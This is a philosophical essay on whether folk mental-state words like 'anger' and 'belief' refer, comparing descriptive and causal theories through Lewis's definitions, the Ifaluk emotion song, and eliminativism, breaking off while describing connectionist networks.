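# Causal and Descriptive Theories of Reference for Folk Mental-State Terms

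## Reference, folk theories of mind and the two questions in dispute

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or state it stands for, called its referent. "Nairobi" refers to a city, "gold" to a metal, and "anger", if it refers to anything, to a state that people get into. A theory of reference explains why a word has the referent it does, such as why "gold" stands for that metal and not for another that looks like it. This is harder to explain for words about the mind, because nobody can hold up a sample of somebody else's anger, and communities disagree, sometimes sharply, about what anger is, what causes it and what it entitles people to do. Two disputes outside the philosophy of language may depend on what connects these words to mental states. Psychologists and anthropologists argue over whether fear and anger occur in every culture, and some philosophers deny that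 there are any beliefs at all.

People need no training to talk about minds. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) list some of what ordinary adults do with mental-state words. They describe one another (Henry VIII wanted a male heir), explain what someone did (he divorced Catherine of Aragon because he wanted a male heir), and predict, mostly correctly, what others will do next. They also agree at once to generalisations they may never have heard before. For example, someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. Such generalisations are called platitudes. A community's folk theory of a mental state is what its members ordinarily believe about the state's causes, effects and place in social life. Some platitudes seem too obvious to state, such as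 that a toothache is a kind of pain, or that people who want something tend to seek it.

Beliefs, desires and many emotions are intentional states, in the technical sense that they are about something. This sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. Anna's thought that someone is knocking is about a visitor, and her anger at her brother is about him. A toothache does not seem to be about anything.

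Folk theories differ from place to place. Hoemann et al. (2023), in *What we can learn about emotion by talking with the Hadza* (a people of northern Tanzania), point out that cultures vary in which features of an emotion they emphasize, or count as part of it at all. These features can include a tense stomach, an urge to smile or attack, and the presence of other people.

### Mental-state words as theoretical terms

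Many philosophers mean "theory" literally when they speak of a folk theory of mind. They think "belief" and "pain" get their meaning from that theory, as "electron" got its meaning from the theory that introduced it.

The idea grew out of the failure of behaviourist attempts to define mental words by outward behaviour, some of which Stich (1983) reviews in the chapter *The Theory-Theory*. Carl Hempel proposed that "Paul has a toothache" is short for a list of statements, among them that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is the matter. But an actor can do all of this without feeling pain, and a proud man may hide his agony. Patching the definition means adding that Paul is not pretending, or that he wants others to know, and these conditions use the kind of mental words the definition was supposed to replace.

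Wilfrid Sellars offered a solution in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), in a story he called anthropological science fiction. He imagines prehistoric people whose language covers only public objects and their public properties. He calls this language "Rylean", after Gilbert Ryle, who had treated talk of minds as talk of behaviour and dispositions to behave. In time these people learn to say what an utterance means and to form rough theories about things they do not observe. Then a genius named Jones tries to explain why his fellows act intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that speech is the end of a process that starts inside the speaker, and he models the earlier stages on speech itself. They are a kind of inner speech, but without sound or the movement of a hidden tongue. Because spoken sentences are about things, Jones describes the inner episodes as being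 about things too, and so extends the vocabulary of intentionality from speech to thought.

Finally, Jones teaches people to apply the theory to themselves. When Dick says "I am thinking that p", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports the claim and frowns if it does not. Dick eventually learns to report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour. The language began as pure theory, but people can now use it for introspection. Sellars thought it "most misleading" to say flatly that concepts of thinking are theoretical concepts. He claimed only that comparing them to theoretical concepts helps us understand them.

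In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, David Lewis (1972) used a detective story to show how a theory can give words their meaning. A detective tells a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He says that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and much else about the three. The listeners have never heard these names before, and the detective never defines them. They still learn what the names mean, because his story describes three roles and uses a different name for whoever filled each one. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did everything in the story, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

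The logic is simple enough to write down. Let T[X, Y, Z] be the whole story as one long sentence. Replace the three names with variables and the result is "there are an x, a y and a z such that T[x, y, z]". This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, and it carries the same information in the old vocabulary without using the new names. Lewis holds that the detective also implies that only one trio fits, which yields a definition:

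(X, Y, Z) = the one trio (x, y, z) such that T[x, y, z].

If no three people come close to fitting the story, the names refer to nobody. Lewis was inclined to say the same if two different trios fitted equally well. Even then, the names would have a meaning, because a listener knows whom they would refer to if the story were true. "The moon of Venus" has a meaning in the same way, although Venus has no moon.

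Lewis applies the murder example to the mind by replacing the detective's story with platitudes about mental states. These are whatever everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how mental states interact with stimuli, behaviour and one another. "Pain", "belief" and other mental-state terms replace X, Y and Z. Pain is then whatever state occupies the pain role, a state that pinpricks and burns tend to cause and that tends to cause wincing and pulling away. The definition leaves open what kind of state that is. Stich notes that theory-theorists count this as a virtue, because a Cartesian who thinks pain is a state of an immaterial mind and a neurologist who thinks it is a brain state can mean the same thing by "pain" while disagreeing about what it is.

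Nobody supposes that Jones existed, and Lewis says outright that the invention of common-sense psychology as a new theory is a myth. But he thinks it may be a good myth, meaning that mental-state words mean just what they would mean if it were true. He calls this a working hypothesis, admits that he has not tested it, and offers as his only evidence that the platitudes of common-sense psychology seem close to true by definition. That is thin support for a thesis with a large consequence, which is that mental-state words name nothing unless the folk theory is more or less true.

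Stich credits Adam Morton with the name "theory-theory," which has caused some confusion. Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, complains that philosophers use it both for the view that people read one another's minds by relying on a theory and for a view of what mental states are. The claim that matters for reference is the one about how mental-state words get their meaning. That claim could be true even if people read minds by another method, such as imagining themselves in the other person's place.

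A fair objection is that ordinary people cannot state this theory. Stich and Ravenscroft remark that a neighbour asked for the theory of mind she has taught her children will not know what the question means. They reply, on behalf of the theory-theory, that the theory may be tacit. Cognitive scientists routinely explain abilities by rules that people follow without being able to recite them, and many linguists explain the ability to recognise a grammatical sentence in this way. But this reply makes "folk theory" ambiguous. It can now mean either the platitudes that people accept when they hear them or the hidden rules that lead people to accept them, and the two need not match. Lewis meant the platitudes, and anthropologists who record what a community says about its emotions are also collecting public statements of this kind.

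Belief is harder for the theory-theory to explain than pain. A pinprick typically causes a pricking pain, which typically causes the person to pull the finger away. But nothing in particular typically causes the belief that the economy is in bad shape, as Stich observes, and the belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) has little effect on what most people who hold it do. That leaves the links between beliefs, of which there are infinitely many. Lewis had suggested in a footnote that belief is a single state relating a person to a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number, so one general platitude could cover endless particular beliefs. Such a platitude would still have to specify which inferences count, but people differ over which inferences they expect others to draw, and Stich doubts that anyone can make the selection without being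 arbitrary.

### Sameness and emptiness

If mental-state words come with folk theories, two questions arise that are easy to confuse. The sameness question is whether two communities with different folk theories are talking about the same state. The emptiness question is whether a word names anything if its folk theory is largely false.

The people of Ifaluk, an atoll in Micronesia, have a word, *song*, for a state that resembles anger. Mallon and Stich (2000), in *The Odd Couple*, take the case from anthropologist Catherine Lutz's fieldwork. On Ifaluk a person can be *song* only with justification, so in a quarrel between two people at most one of them really is. English speakers see nothing odd in two people being angry with each other. Even if both words refer to real states of mind, it remains an open question whether they refer to the same one.

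Jones's tribe is in the opposite situation. Everyone in it learned the same theory from the same teacher, so nobody has reason to wonder whether two speakers mean different states by "thought". But Jones may have been wrong. Stich and Ravenscroft suggest that he might turn out to be more like Velikovsky than Newton. Velikovsky's discredited theory held that planets nearly collided with the Earth in historical times. Later thinkers might explain the same behaviour better without positing inner speech, in which case every report of a thought ever made in the tribe might be false. Eliminativists, who hold that beliefs and desires do not exist because the folk theory that posits them is false, think that people today are in much the same position.

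The answers constrain each other in one case. If both communities' words are empty, there is no state for them to share, so the sameness question does not arise. But discovering that *song* and anger are different states would give no reason to think that either word is empty.

### Whales and witches

Both questions also arise for subjects other than the mind. People have held false theories about many things, and in some cases they were still referring to something real.

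Whales are a favorable precedent. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, people once called the whale and the sturgeon the royal fish, and the great fish that swallowed Jonah is also called a whale. The classification came before a New York jury in 1818, in *Maurice v. Judd*. James Maurice, an inspector of fish oil, demanded fees on whale oil that the oil merchant Judd had bought without inspection. Judd replied that the law on fish oils did not cover whale oil. Phillips, in *Cetacean semantics*, quotes the naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill, who testified "that a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury still sided with the inspector, and Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, in *On Whales and Fish*, report that the verdict shocked most people then, as it does now.

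The trial is a messier example than it first looks. Phillips argues, in the abstract on PhilArchive, that the real disagreement was over what the statute meant by "fish oil". The word "fish" has also been used very broadly at times, so a sailor who called the whale a fish may not have been making a zoological mistake. But these doubts are about what "fish" meant and don't affect the reference of "whale". Maurice, Judd and Mitchill were talking about the same large animals, and so was anyone before them who really believed they were close relatives of the cod.

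By contrast, nobody now says that witches existed and that inquisitors merely described them badly. Inquisitors blamed them for local catastrophes, and Stich and Ravenscroft class witches with the gods whom Homer invoked to explain the outcome of battles. In both cases the events were real but their supposed causes were not. Yet the inquisitors could point to real people and call them witches, though none of them was a witch.

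Anyone who says that the inquisitors made the bigger mistake has to explain how to measure a mistake and why its size should matter, and theories of reference disagree about this. The descriptive answer dominated until the early 1970s, when Saul Kripke, Keith Donnellan, Hilary Putnam and others attacked it, as Raatikainen recounts in *Indeterminacy and reference*. Kripke and Putnam proposed instead that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help to determine what the speaker's words refer to, as Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*.

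On a descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits, or best fits, the description that speakers associate with it. Two communities then talk about the same state if that state fits both of their descriptions well enough, and a word refers to nothing if nothing comes close to fitting its description.

On a causal-historical theory, a word refers to whatever speakers first attached it to, and later speakers inherit that reference even if they are, in Michael Devitt's phrase, "very ignorant, even wrong" about the thing. Two communities therefore refer to the same mental state if their words trace back to it, and a word refers to nothing if there was nothing of the right sort for its first speakers to attach it to.

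## The thick-description view: a term means what its culture says about the state

If a word refers to whatever fits a description, what it refers to depends heavily on how detailed the description is. "A bad feeling towards someone who has wronged you" would probably fit a state that people get into everywhere. If the description also mentions road rage, flags and the meaning of a raised middle finger, far fewer people have a state that fits it. The thick-description view is a descriptive theory on which the description includes most of the local detail that a culture attaches to a state. Several anthropologists who deny that anger is universal seem to rely on this view. An example about winking best shows its appeal.

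Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each contract their right eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is winking at an accomplice. Ryle calls the difference "immense but unphotographable" (quoted in Slingerland, *Mind-Body Dualism and the Two Cultures*), because the two might look the same on film. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed the example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). He explains that the winker acts deliberately, addresses one person in particular, sends a definite message, uses a code that his society has established, and keeps the rest of the company out of it. A third boy might parody the wink, and might practise his parody at home in front of a mirror. "Rapidly contracting his right eyelid" is a thin description that is true of all three boys. A thick description identifies what each of them is doing. Geertz thought that ethnography consists of thick description.

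He also drew the stronger conclusion that without the public code there would be no winks at all. Someone who grows up where nobody winks can close one eye, but it won't be a wink. Emotion words may work the same way. If so, a person could be in the same bodily and brain state as an angry American and still not be angry, because the practices that make that state anger would be missing. This claim goes beyond Geertz, who was describing a method for understanding what people do and offered no theory of reference.

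Slingerland objects that the contrast between thick and thin description makes no sense without mind-body dualism, since it places human meaning beyond anything physical. Some defenders of the humanities may understand the contrast that way. But the difference between a wink and a twitch depends on people who have learned a code and expect others to know it, not on an immaterial mind.

### What the Ifaluk mean by *song*

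The best-known thick description of an emotion comes from Catherine Lutz's fieldwork on Ifaluk, a coral atoll of about 430 people. When Lutz asked islanders what *song* was, they answered with situations. In *Situation Based Emotion Frames And The Cultural Construction of Emotions*, Lutz (1981) reports their answers that people are *song* when they hear false gossip about themselves, when a pig eats the food they have just made, or when someone refuses them a thing they had a right to ask for. The islanders said little about physical symptoms. Lutz compares their answers with a study by the psychologist Joel Davitz, in which 50 Americans ticked phrases that described their experience of anger. The most popular phrase, chosen by 72 percent, was about rising blood pressure, and tight faces, quick pulses and clenched fists were also common choices.

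People on Ifaluk typically feel *song* when someone else has broken a rule or fallen short of a value. Among the island's many rules, Mallon and Stich list taboos that keep menstruating women out of the taro gardens and men out of the birth houses. They add that laziness, loudness and failing to share also provoke *song*. The offence need not harm anyone, but frustration alone is not enough to provoke *song*. Someone who has to obey a proper rule when she would rather do something else is *ngush*, and the irritability of a sick person is *tipmochmoch*. An American in either situation might just say she was angry.

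This moral condition means that at most one party to a quarrel can be *song*, since by the island's standards only one side can be in the right. Both may feel wronged and call themselves *song*, but one of them is then mistaken about his own emotion. An argument over who did wrong is therefore also an argument over who is *song*, and Lutz found such arguments at the centre of everyday politics. Mallon and Stich point out that even the English phrase "justifiably angry" differs from *song*, because it can apply to both sides. According to a summary of Lutz's later work on the website Peaceful Societies, *song* also tends to be directed by chiefs at commoners, by the old at the young and by men at women. People of lower rank can respond to an affront with *song*, though apparently nobody directs it at the chiefs.

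A person who is *song* may refuse to speak or eat with the offender. More often, the offender hears of the complaint through gossip. In extreme cases the aggrieved person fasts, threatens suicide or threatens to burn down the offender's house. The islanders do not expect a physical attack. An offender who learns of the other's *song* typically feels *metagu*, a kind of fear or anxiety, which leads to calmer behaviour and often to an apology, a fine or a gift. The aggrieved person can then forget the matter. *Metagu* is narrower than English "fear", since the islanders do not use the word for the fright of a coconut crashing down beside them.

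*Ker*, an excited happiness, is the part of the network least familiar to a Western reader. The islanders find it pleasant but morally suspect, because a person who feels it is less afraid of other people and may start to show off or misbehave. The misbehaviour provokes *song*, which causes *metagu* in the offender, and *metagu* restores good behaviour. An explanation of *song* that omitted *ker* and *metagu* would leave out much of what an islander knows about it.

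### From a different description to a different state

Getting from these differences to the conclusion that anger does not exist on Ifaluk requires a theory of reference. Mallon and Stich develop one from Lewis's definition of mental-state words, which is vague about how much of what a community believes about its emotions belongs to the folk theory that defines the words, and about how much of that theory must be true of a state for a word to refer to it. An "opulent" theory of meaning includes a great deal of what an ethnographer like Lutz records in the folk theory, while an "austere" one includes only a small part. A "high accuracy" theory of reference requires most of the folk theory to be true of the state, while a "low accuracy" theory tolerates much more error. Mallon and Stich call the combination of opulence and high accuracy the "thick description theory."

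(The word "thick" has other uses in philosophy. A thick ethical concept, such as cruelty, describes and evaluates at once, and "thick belief" is belief that involves some emotional commitment or endorsement. *Song* looks like a thick ethical concept too, but the thick-description view would apply equally to a word with no moral content.)

An example with invented numbers shows why the view needs both parts. Suppose English speakers accept a hundred platitudes about anger, and some state on Ifaluk fits forty of them. That state is not anger if it has to fit most of the hundred, but it is if thirty are enough. If only the ten most basic platitudes count and the state fits eight of them, it is anger even if it has to fit most of them.

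With both parts in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. "Anger" gets its meaning from what English speakers commonly know about anger.
2. This includes a great deal of local detail. Burning the national flag, shouting racial insults or touching a stranger is likely to provoke anger, and anger often leads to a heated exchange and occasionally to violence.
3. A state counts as anger only if most of this is true of it.
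4. No state that the Ifaluk get into has most of these causes and effects.
5. So there is no anger on Ifaluk, and anger is not universal.

The same reasoning shows that there is no *song* in America, where the news that a menstruating woman has been gardening provokes no emotion. Mallon and Stich emphasise that the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about psychological mechanisms, so someone could accept that all humans inherit the same emotional mechanisms and still conclude that anger exists only in some cultures.

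The argument has a gap, though, because a description specific to one culture can pick out something found in many. "The colour of London's buses" is a local description, but the colour it picks out, red, is found all over the world. Similarly, a description drawn from American life might pick out a state that people on Ifaluk also experience, even if it has different causes there and leads to different behaviour. Lewis's definition of pain as whatever state occupies the pain role invites this reading. To rule it out, a defender has to insist that a state is anger only where it actually has the causes and effects that English speakers describe. The comparison with winking supports this, because an eyelid movement is a wink only where the code exists. The argument therefore depends on anger being more like a wink than a colour, and adding ethnographic detail does not settle which it is.

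*Song* is probably like a wink in this respect. Two islanders could feel exactly the same in a quarrel, and only the one in the right would be *song*. But many words combine a condition with a requirement about its circumstances. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a burn from a stove looks just the same. If *song* is anger plus a moral verdict, then *song* and anger are different and the Ifaluk have both. Lutz resists this reading, warning that even "justified anger", the more accurate translation, wrongly suggests that *song* and "anger" share referents.

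English usage doesn't favour the wink model for "anger" either. English speakers say that babies get angry and that Achilles was angry with Agamemnon, though neither babies nor Achilles would respond to a burning flag. A thick-description theorist can answer that English speakers are wrong about this, since the view requires only most of their beliefs about anger to be true. But rejecting this belief is awkward for a theory on which ordinary beliefs determine what the word means.

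The fourth step is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on how finely one describes the causes. *Song* and anger share few causes if each taboo counts separately, but many if the cause is "someone broke a rule that matters", and the sulking, disapproving looks and apologies match as well. The contrast over violence is also questionable. Lutz describes Ifaluk as one of the least violent societies in the world, but *A Not So Perfect Peace* (1991) draws on early ethnographies and islanders' recollections to argue that its culture was violent in many respects before contact with outsiders and even in recent times. Peaceful Societies reports that the islanders recognise that justifiable anger could lead to aggression and rely on self-control to prevent it, and most Americans would say much the same about anger.

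It is uncertain whether social constructionists, who hold that emotions are products of particular cultures, accept the thick-description view. Mallon and Stich admit that the evidence is "less than clear cut", because these writers seldom separate meaning from reference, and they rely on remarks such as Richard Shweder's, that to understand a culture's words for psychological states is to understand a good deal about its values and way of life. Lutz's warning about shared referents is more direct evidence. But she also writes that Ifaluk emotion words refer primarily to interactions between a person and the surroundings, which are not mental states in the usual sense. And she expects many of the situations that emotion words group together to be universal. Mallon and Stich may have attributed to constructionists a theory that the constructionist conclusion needs but that constructionists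 do not quite hold.

### Belief as a second case

The argument extends beyond emotions. Lutz reports that the Ifaluk do not distinguish emotion from thought and have no single word for either. They instead distinguish two kinds of inner process, *nunuwan* and *tip-*, of which *tip-* is more wilful and owes more to individual desire. If emotions differ because folk theories differ, kinds of thought might differ for the same reason.

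Rodney Needham, an Oxford anthropologist, had raised this possibility for belief in *Belief, Language and Experience* (1972). He had worked among the Penan of Borneo and realised that he did not know how to say "I believe in God" in their language. E. E. Evans-Pritchard had already written that the Nuer of Sudan had no word that could stand for "I believe". Needham compared the words translators in many languages had used for "believe", and found that some of them also meant trusting or obeying. He also traced how Christian ideas of faith had shaped the English word. He concluded that belief is not a state or capacity that all people share, and that ethnographers should stop assuming it is when they report what a people believes.

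A thick-description theorist can restate the comparative half of this in the same form as the anger argument. English speakers connect belief with creeds, evidence, sincerity, and having to answer for one's opinions. On this view, if no state in a community has most of these connections, nobody there has beliefs. But the absence of a word is weak evidence that the state is absent, since a state can fit the English description without having a name in the local language. A Penan hunter who walks back to the tree where he left his knife seems to believe that the knife is there, whether or not his language has a word for belief. The theorist would have to reply that the hunter's state is simpler than belief and needs another name.

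Besides his argument from translation, Needham argued that no distinctive feeling or behaviour marks out belief, even among English speakers. If he was right, and English speakers take belief to be a distinct inner state, then part of their account of belief is false. If that account contained enough errors of this kind, a high accuracy standard would leave "belief" without a referent in English-speaking societies as well as in Borneo.

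### If every platitude counts

The view also has trouble with differences between speakers of the same language. Mallon and Stich note that Lewis-style definitions are holistic, because the whole folk theory helps to define each of its terms. If the theory is opulent, a disagreement about almost anything in it changes the meaning of every term. Suppose one sister thinks that bottled-up anger makes people ill and the other thinks this is a myth. They then mean slightly different things by "anger", and also by "fear" and "shame", whose definitions mention anger. Taken strictly, the view implies that hardly any two people mean the same thing by a mental-state word. The sisters could not disagree about anger, since each would be talking about a different state, and a sister who changed her mind about it would start using "anger" to refer to a different state.

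Davitz's respondents varied in how they described anger. Of the nine phrases about anger that Lutz reproduces, only the one about blood pressure was ticked by more than two thirds of them, and several were ticked by little more than half. If people had ticked the phrases independently of one another, any two of them would on average have agreed about only five of the nine. Ticking a phrase about one's own experience is not the same as accepting a platitude about everybody's, so the figures don't directly measure disagreement over the folk theory, but they do suggest that a detailed description of anger won't be the same for everyone who uses the word.

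A defender can reply that the objection is about meaning, and that sharing a referent requires less agreement than sharing a meaning. Two people with different descriptions can still refer to the same state if it fits most of both. This answers the case of the sisters, who agree about nearly everything else. But the defender must then allow the Ifaluk the same leeway, and so needs a standard by which two Americans can refer to the same state despite their differences but an American and an islander can't. "Most" is too vague to provide one without a way of counting platitudes, and the count, as with the taboos, depends on how finely someone chooses to describe them.

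Another reply is that the description belongs to the community, not to each speaker. Lewis's platitudes were common knowledge, so the sisters' disputed opinion about bottled-up anger would not be among them. This reply is better, and it suits Ifaluk, where a few hundred people share a small island and its chiefs have final authority on morality. It suits America less well, since Lutz herself calls America a complex society of many cultures, with much disagreement over values and rules. Its members may have little common knowledge about anger. In that case the shared description is thin, and the argument that anger is local loses the detail it relied on. The defender could divide America into smaller communities, each with its own thick description, but then anger in Boston might be a different emotion from anger in rural Texas, which few constructionists have wanted to say.

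Agreement can be hard to establish even for one small community. Mallon and Stich mention Jean Briggs's claim that anger is unknown among the Inuit. In *Ukta concept for anger*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett says that this Inuit group does have a word translated as "anger", but that it is unclear what the word refers to. The concept resembles the English one on one interpretation and is closer to childish, dangerous behaviour on another. A thick-description theorist would have to decide which account of the local folk theory is correct before saying whether these Inuit and English speakers name the same thing.

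Finally, the defender could give some platitudes more weight than others. The platitude that someone has done wrong seems more central to *song* than any platitude about taro gardens, and Lutz identifies a typical situation behind the many examples. Speakers could then disagree about the details and still share a referent. But giving the central platitudes more weight makes the local details matter less, and those details made the description thick.

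The view has another problem, even if everyone in a community agrees. Because a state must fit most of the folk theory, a community can never be badly wrong about a state it has a word for. If most of what the Ifaluk believe about *song* turned out to be false, the view would imply that *song* had never existed. Few people would accept the same conclusion about whales, because "whale" seems to refer to whales however much its speakers get wrong about them. A descriptive theory that allows for such large mistakes must require less than a thick description does.

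## Descriptions that allow for error, and the argument that there are no beliefs

David Lewis saw why a description should not have to fit perfectly. Suppose the detective in his story makes one small mistake, and Y went to the attic at 11:37 instead of 11:17. If the description had to fit perfectly, "X", "Y" and "Z" would refer to nobody, although three people did everything else in the story. Lewis therefore let the names refer to the trio that best fits the story, provided that it fits well enough and no other trio fits equally well. If mental-state words work the same way, a community can be wrong about a state and still refer to it. The best-known argument that there are no beliefs depends on how wrong the community can be before its words stop referring.

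### From platitudes to a definition

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, worked out his method for scientific theories two years before he applied it to the mind. The definition has the same form as in the detective story, except that T is now all the platitudes about mental states joined into one long sentence:

t = ιx T[x]

Here t is the whole list of mental-state terms, x is a matching list of variables, and T[x] is the folk theory with those variables in place of the terms. The symbol ι (iota) means "the one and only", so the terms name the only list of states that the folk theory is true of.

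This method avoids the circularity that defeated the behaviourists. The platitudes about belief mention desire and vice versa, so nobody could define either word first and then use it to define the other. Lewis defines all the mental-state terms at once, without using any of them to define the others.

One consequence is that the terms either all refer or all fail to refer. If no list of states comes near to fitting the folk theory, neither "pain" nor "belief" names anything. This is awkward for anyone who wants to deny only that there are beliefs, because a person who has just stepped on a nail would not be in pain if the folk theory were wrong enough about how people reason. An eliminativist could avoid this by giving pain a separate folk theory, but would then have to explain where one theory ends and the other begins.

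The formula as it stands does not allow for error, since T is a conjunction and one false platitude makes all of it false. Lewis suggests two repairs. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he proposes finding a weaker theory that is true of exactly those things that nearly fit the original, and using it in the definition, but he does not supply such a theory. His paper on the mind is more specific. It replaces the conjunction of all the platitudes with a list of alternatives, each of which joins most of them, so that no single platitude is indispensable. With three platitudes A, B and C, the theory becomes "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". With ten platitudes, there are 210 ways to choose six, and states that fit any one of these selections are good enough.

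There is still a limit to how much a theory can get wrong before its terms refer to nothing. Chemists once thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Lewis thinks that nothing comes close to fitting their theory. We therefore say that there is no phlogiston, rather than that phlogiston exists and chemists misdescribed it.

People also revise their theories, and *How to Define Theoretical Terms* considers whether the current or the original version defines the term. If the current version does, every correction changes the meaning of the words, and two physicists who disagree about the exact value of a constant mean different things by "electron". If the original version does, the meaning stays the same, but a historian of physics may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. The original version will also contain mistakes, so the word can keep referring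 only if it can refer to something that nearly fits that version. Lewis thought either answer could be defended despite its drawbacks and hoped the truth lay in between. Allowing near fits helps in both cases, because one state can fit most of the old version and most of the new one.

### Ten platitudes about belief

Lewis's requirement that a term's referent satisfy most of the platitudes gives every platitude the same weight. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, objects that some assumptions are closer to the meaning of a term than others, and that nobody has a reliable way of counting assumptions. He suggests scoring each candidate by how well it fits the assumptions, with more weight on those that matter most to the definition. The term refers to a candidate if its score is reasonably high.

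Papineau gives no numbers, so the weights below are invented. Suppose the folk theory of belief consists of ten platitudes, and brain scientists discover a kind of state, K, that fits only the first five.

| | Platitude | Weight | Does K fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeing that something is so usually makes a person believe it. | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | People tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. | 4 | Yes |
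| 3 | Beliefs can be true or false. | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Someone who believes that p, and that p implies q, tends to believe that q. | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | People have beliefs that they are not thinking about at the moment. | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | The same belief guides what a person says and what she does. | 3 | No |
| 7 | When someone draws a conclusion, some of her beliefs led to it and others played no part. | 3 | No |
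| 8 | A person can lose one belief and keep all the rest. | 2 | No |
| 9 | People usually know what they believe. | 2 | No |
| 10 | People can usually say why they believe something. | 2 | No |

K scores 18 out of 30. If no other state scores higher, whether there are beliefs depends on how many of the platitudes count and how high a score a state needs to qualify as belief.

| Platitudes that count | K's score | More than 50% needed | At least 70% needed | At least 90% needed |
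|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 18 of 30 (60%) | K is belief | No beliefs | No beliefs |
| First seven | 18 of 24 (75%) | K is belief | K is belief | No beliefs |
| First three | 12 of 12 (100%) | K is belief | K is belief | K is belief |

Descriptive theories differ in how much of the folk theory can be false before the word names nothing. A thick description counts all ten platitudes and requires those worth at least 90 percent of the points to be true, so at most 3 points' worth can be false. A tolerant description also counts all ten but requires only more than half of the points, so up to 14 points' worth can be false. A thin description counts only the first three platitudes, so the other seven, worth 18 points, can all be false, though at the 90 percent standard the first three must all be true.

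Whether "belief" refers to K also depends on how the platitudes are weighted, even if the brain and the platitudes people accept stay the same. If every platitude counts equally, K fits five out of ten, which is not most of them, so "belief" refers to nothing even on Lewis's tolerant view. With the weights in the table, K is belief by the same standard.

### The eliminativist argument

Paul Churchland argued against beliefs and desires in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, notes that Churchland's argument needs an assumption about reference. With that assumption written in as the third premise, the argument runs as follows:

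1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of folk psychology, the folk theory of mind.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. A theoretical term refers only to something that comes close enough to fitting the theory it belongs to.
4. Nothing comes close enough to fitting a radically false theory.
5. So "belief" and "desire" refer to nothing, and there are no beliefs or desires.

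In Pinder's reconstruction, Churchland claims only that science makes it a serious possibility that folk psychology is false, so he concludes that there may well be no beliefs.

Folk psychology contains generalisations that look like laws. For example, someone who fears that p will, other things being equal, want p not to be the case. Churchland supports the first premise by arguing that if these generalisations are the laws of a theory, it is easier to understand how people predict one another's behaviour and how they know that other people have minds.

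He defends the second premise by arguing that folk psychology has made no progress for at least twenty-five centuries, uses categories that do not match those of the physical sciences, and fails to explain a great deal, including sleep, mental illness and the workings of memory. But failing to explain something is different from being wrong about it. None of the ten platitudes above is about sleep, so discovering why people sleep would not lower K's score. A lack of progress would be a bad sign in a research programme, but people may have kept the platitude that thirsty people look for water because it is true.

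Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) looked for an actual mistake in common sense. We ordinarily assume that the belief that makes someone say it will rain also makes her take an umbrella. Stich described experiments in which people's accounts of their own behaviour did not match what seemed to be causing it, and suggested that speech and other behaviour may draw on separate systems. If they do, no state plays both of the roles that common sense gives to belief. This is a better kind of evidence than Churchland's because it would show that a platitude is false, which would subtract 3 points in the example.

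The third premise often goes unstated. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), points out that if common-sense psychology is false, this shows only that it is bad psychology. To conclude that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist also needs a theory of reference, and eliminativists tend to write as if some descriptive theory were true. William Lycan rejects the premise and thinks that "belief" could refer to a state with only a few of the features people ascribe to it.

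Someone who accepts a descriptive theory still has to decide how much error a description can contain before the word fails to refer. If a few mistakes were enough, eliminativism would follow, but Stich objects that it would be trivial, since nobody thought common sense was right about everything. Every scientific theory probably contains a few false claims too, so the same reasoning would show that hardly anything scientists now believe in exists. A more tolerant standard makes the third premise plausible, but the eliminativist then has to show that folk psychology is wrong about much of what defines belief. The evidence about sleep and stagnation falls far short of showing that.

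Stich and Ravenscroft note that some eliminativists also predict that a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs, and that they sometimes seem to infer from this that there are none. That inference needs its own argument. Physics can do without a category of tables and chairs, but this doesn't imply that there are no tables or chairs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* also makes this comparison.

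### Two small networks

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) tried to identify a central claim of folk psychology that a respectable scientific theory contradicts. They chose propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete and semantically interpretable, and that they help to cause other attitudes and behaviour.

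A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it separately, as when someone forgets only where she put her keys. It is semantically interpretable if it makes sense to classify it by what it is about, so that everyone who believes that dogs have fur has something psychological in common.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal part. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to this conclusion. On the common-sense view, he may have relied on the belief about the train alone, the belief about the hotel alone, or both, and there is generally a fact about which it was.

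The scientific theory is connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units that pass activity to others through connections of varying strength. Ramsey, Stich and Garon built a network with 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. They coded 16 simple sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as patterns of ones and zeros across the input units. A training procedure adjusted the connections until the output was close to one for each true sentence and close to zero for each false one. After training, the network also gave correct answers for some sentences outside the training set. They then trained a second network of the same design on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs".

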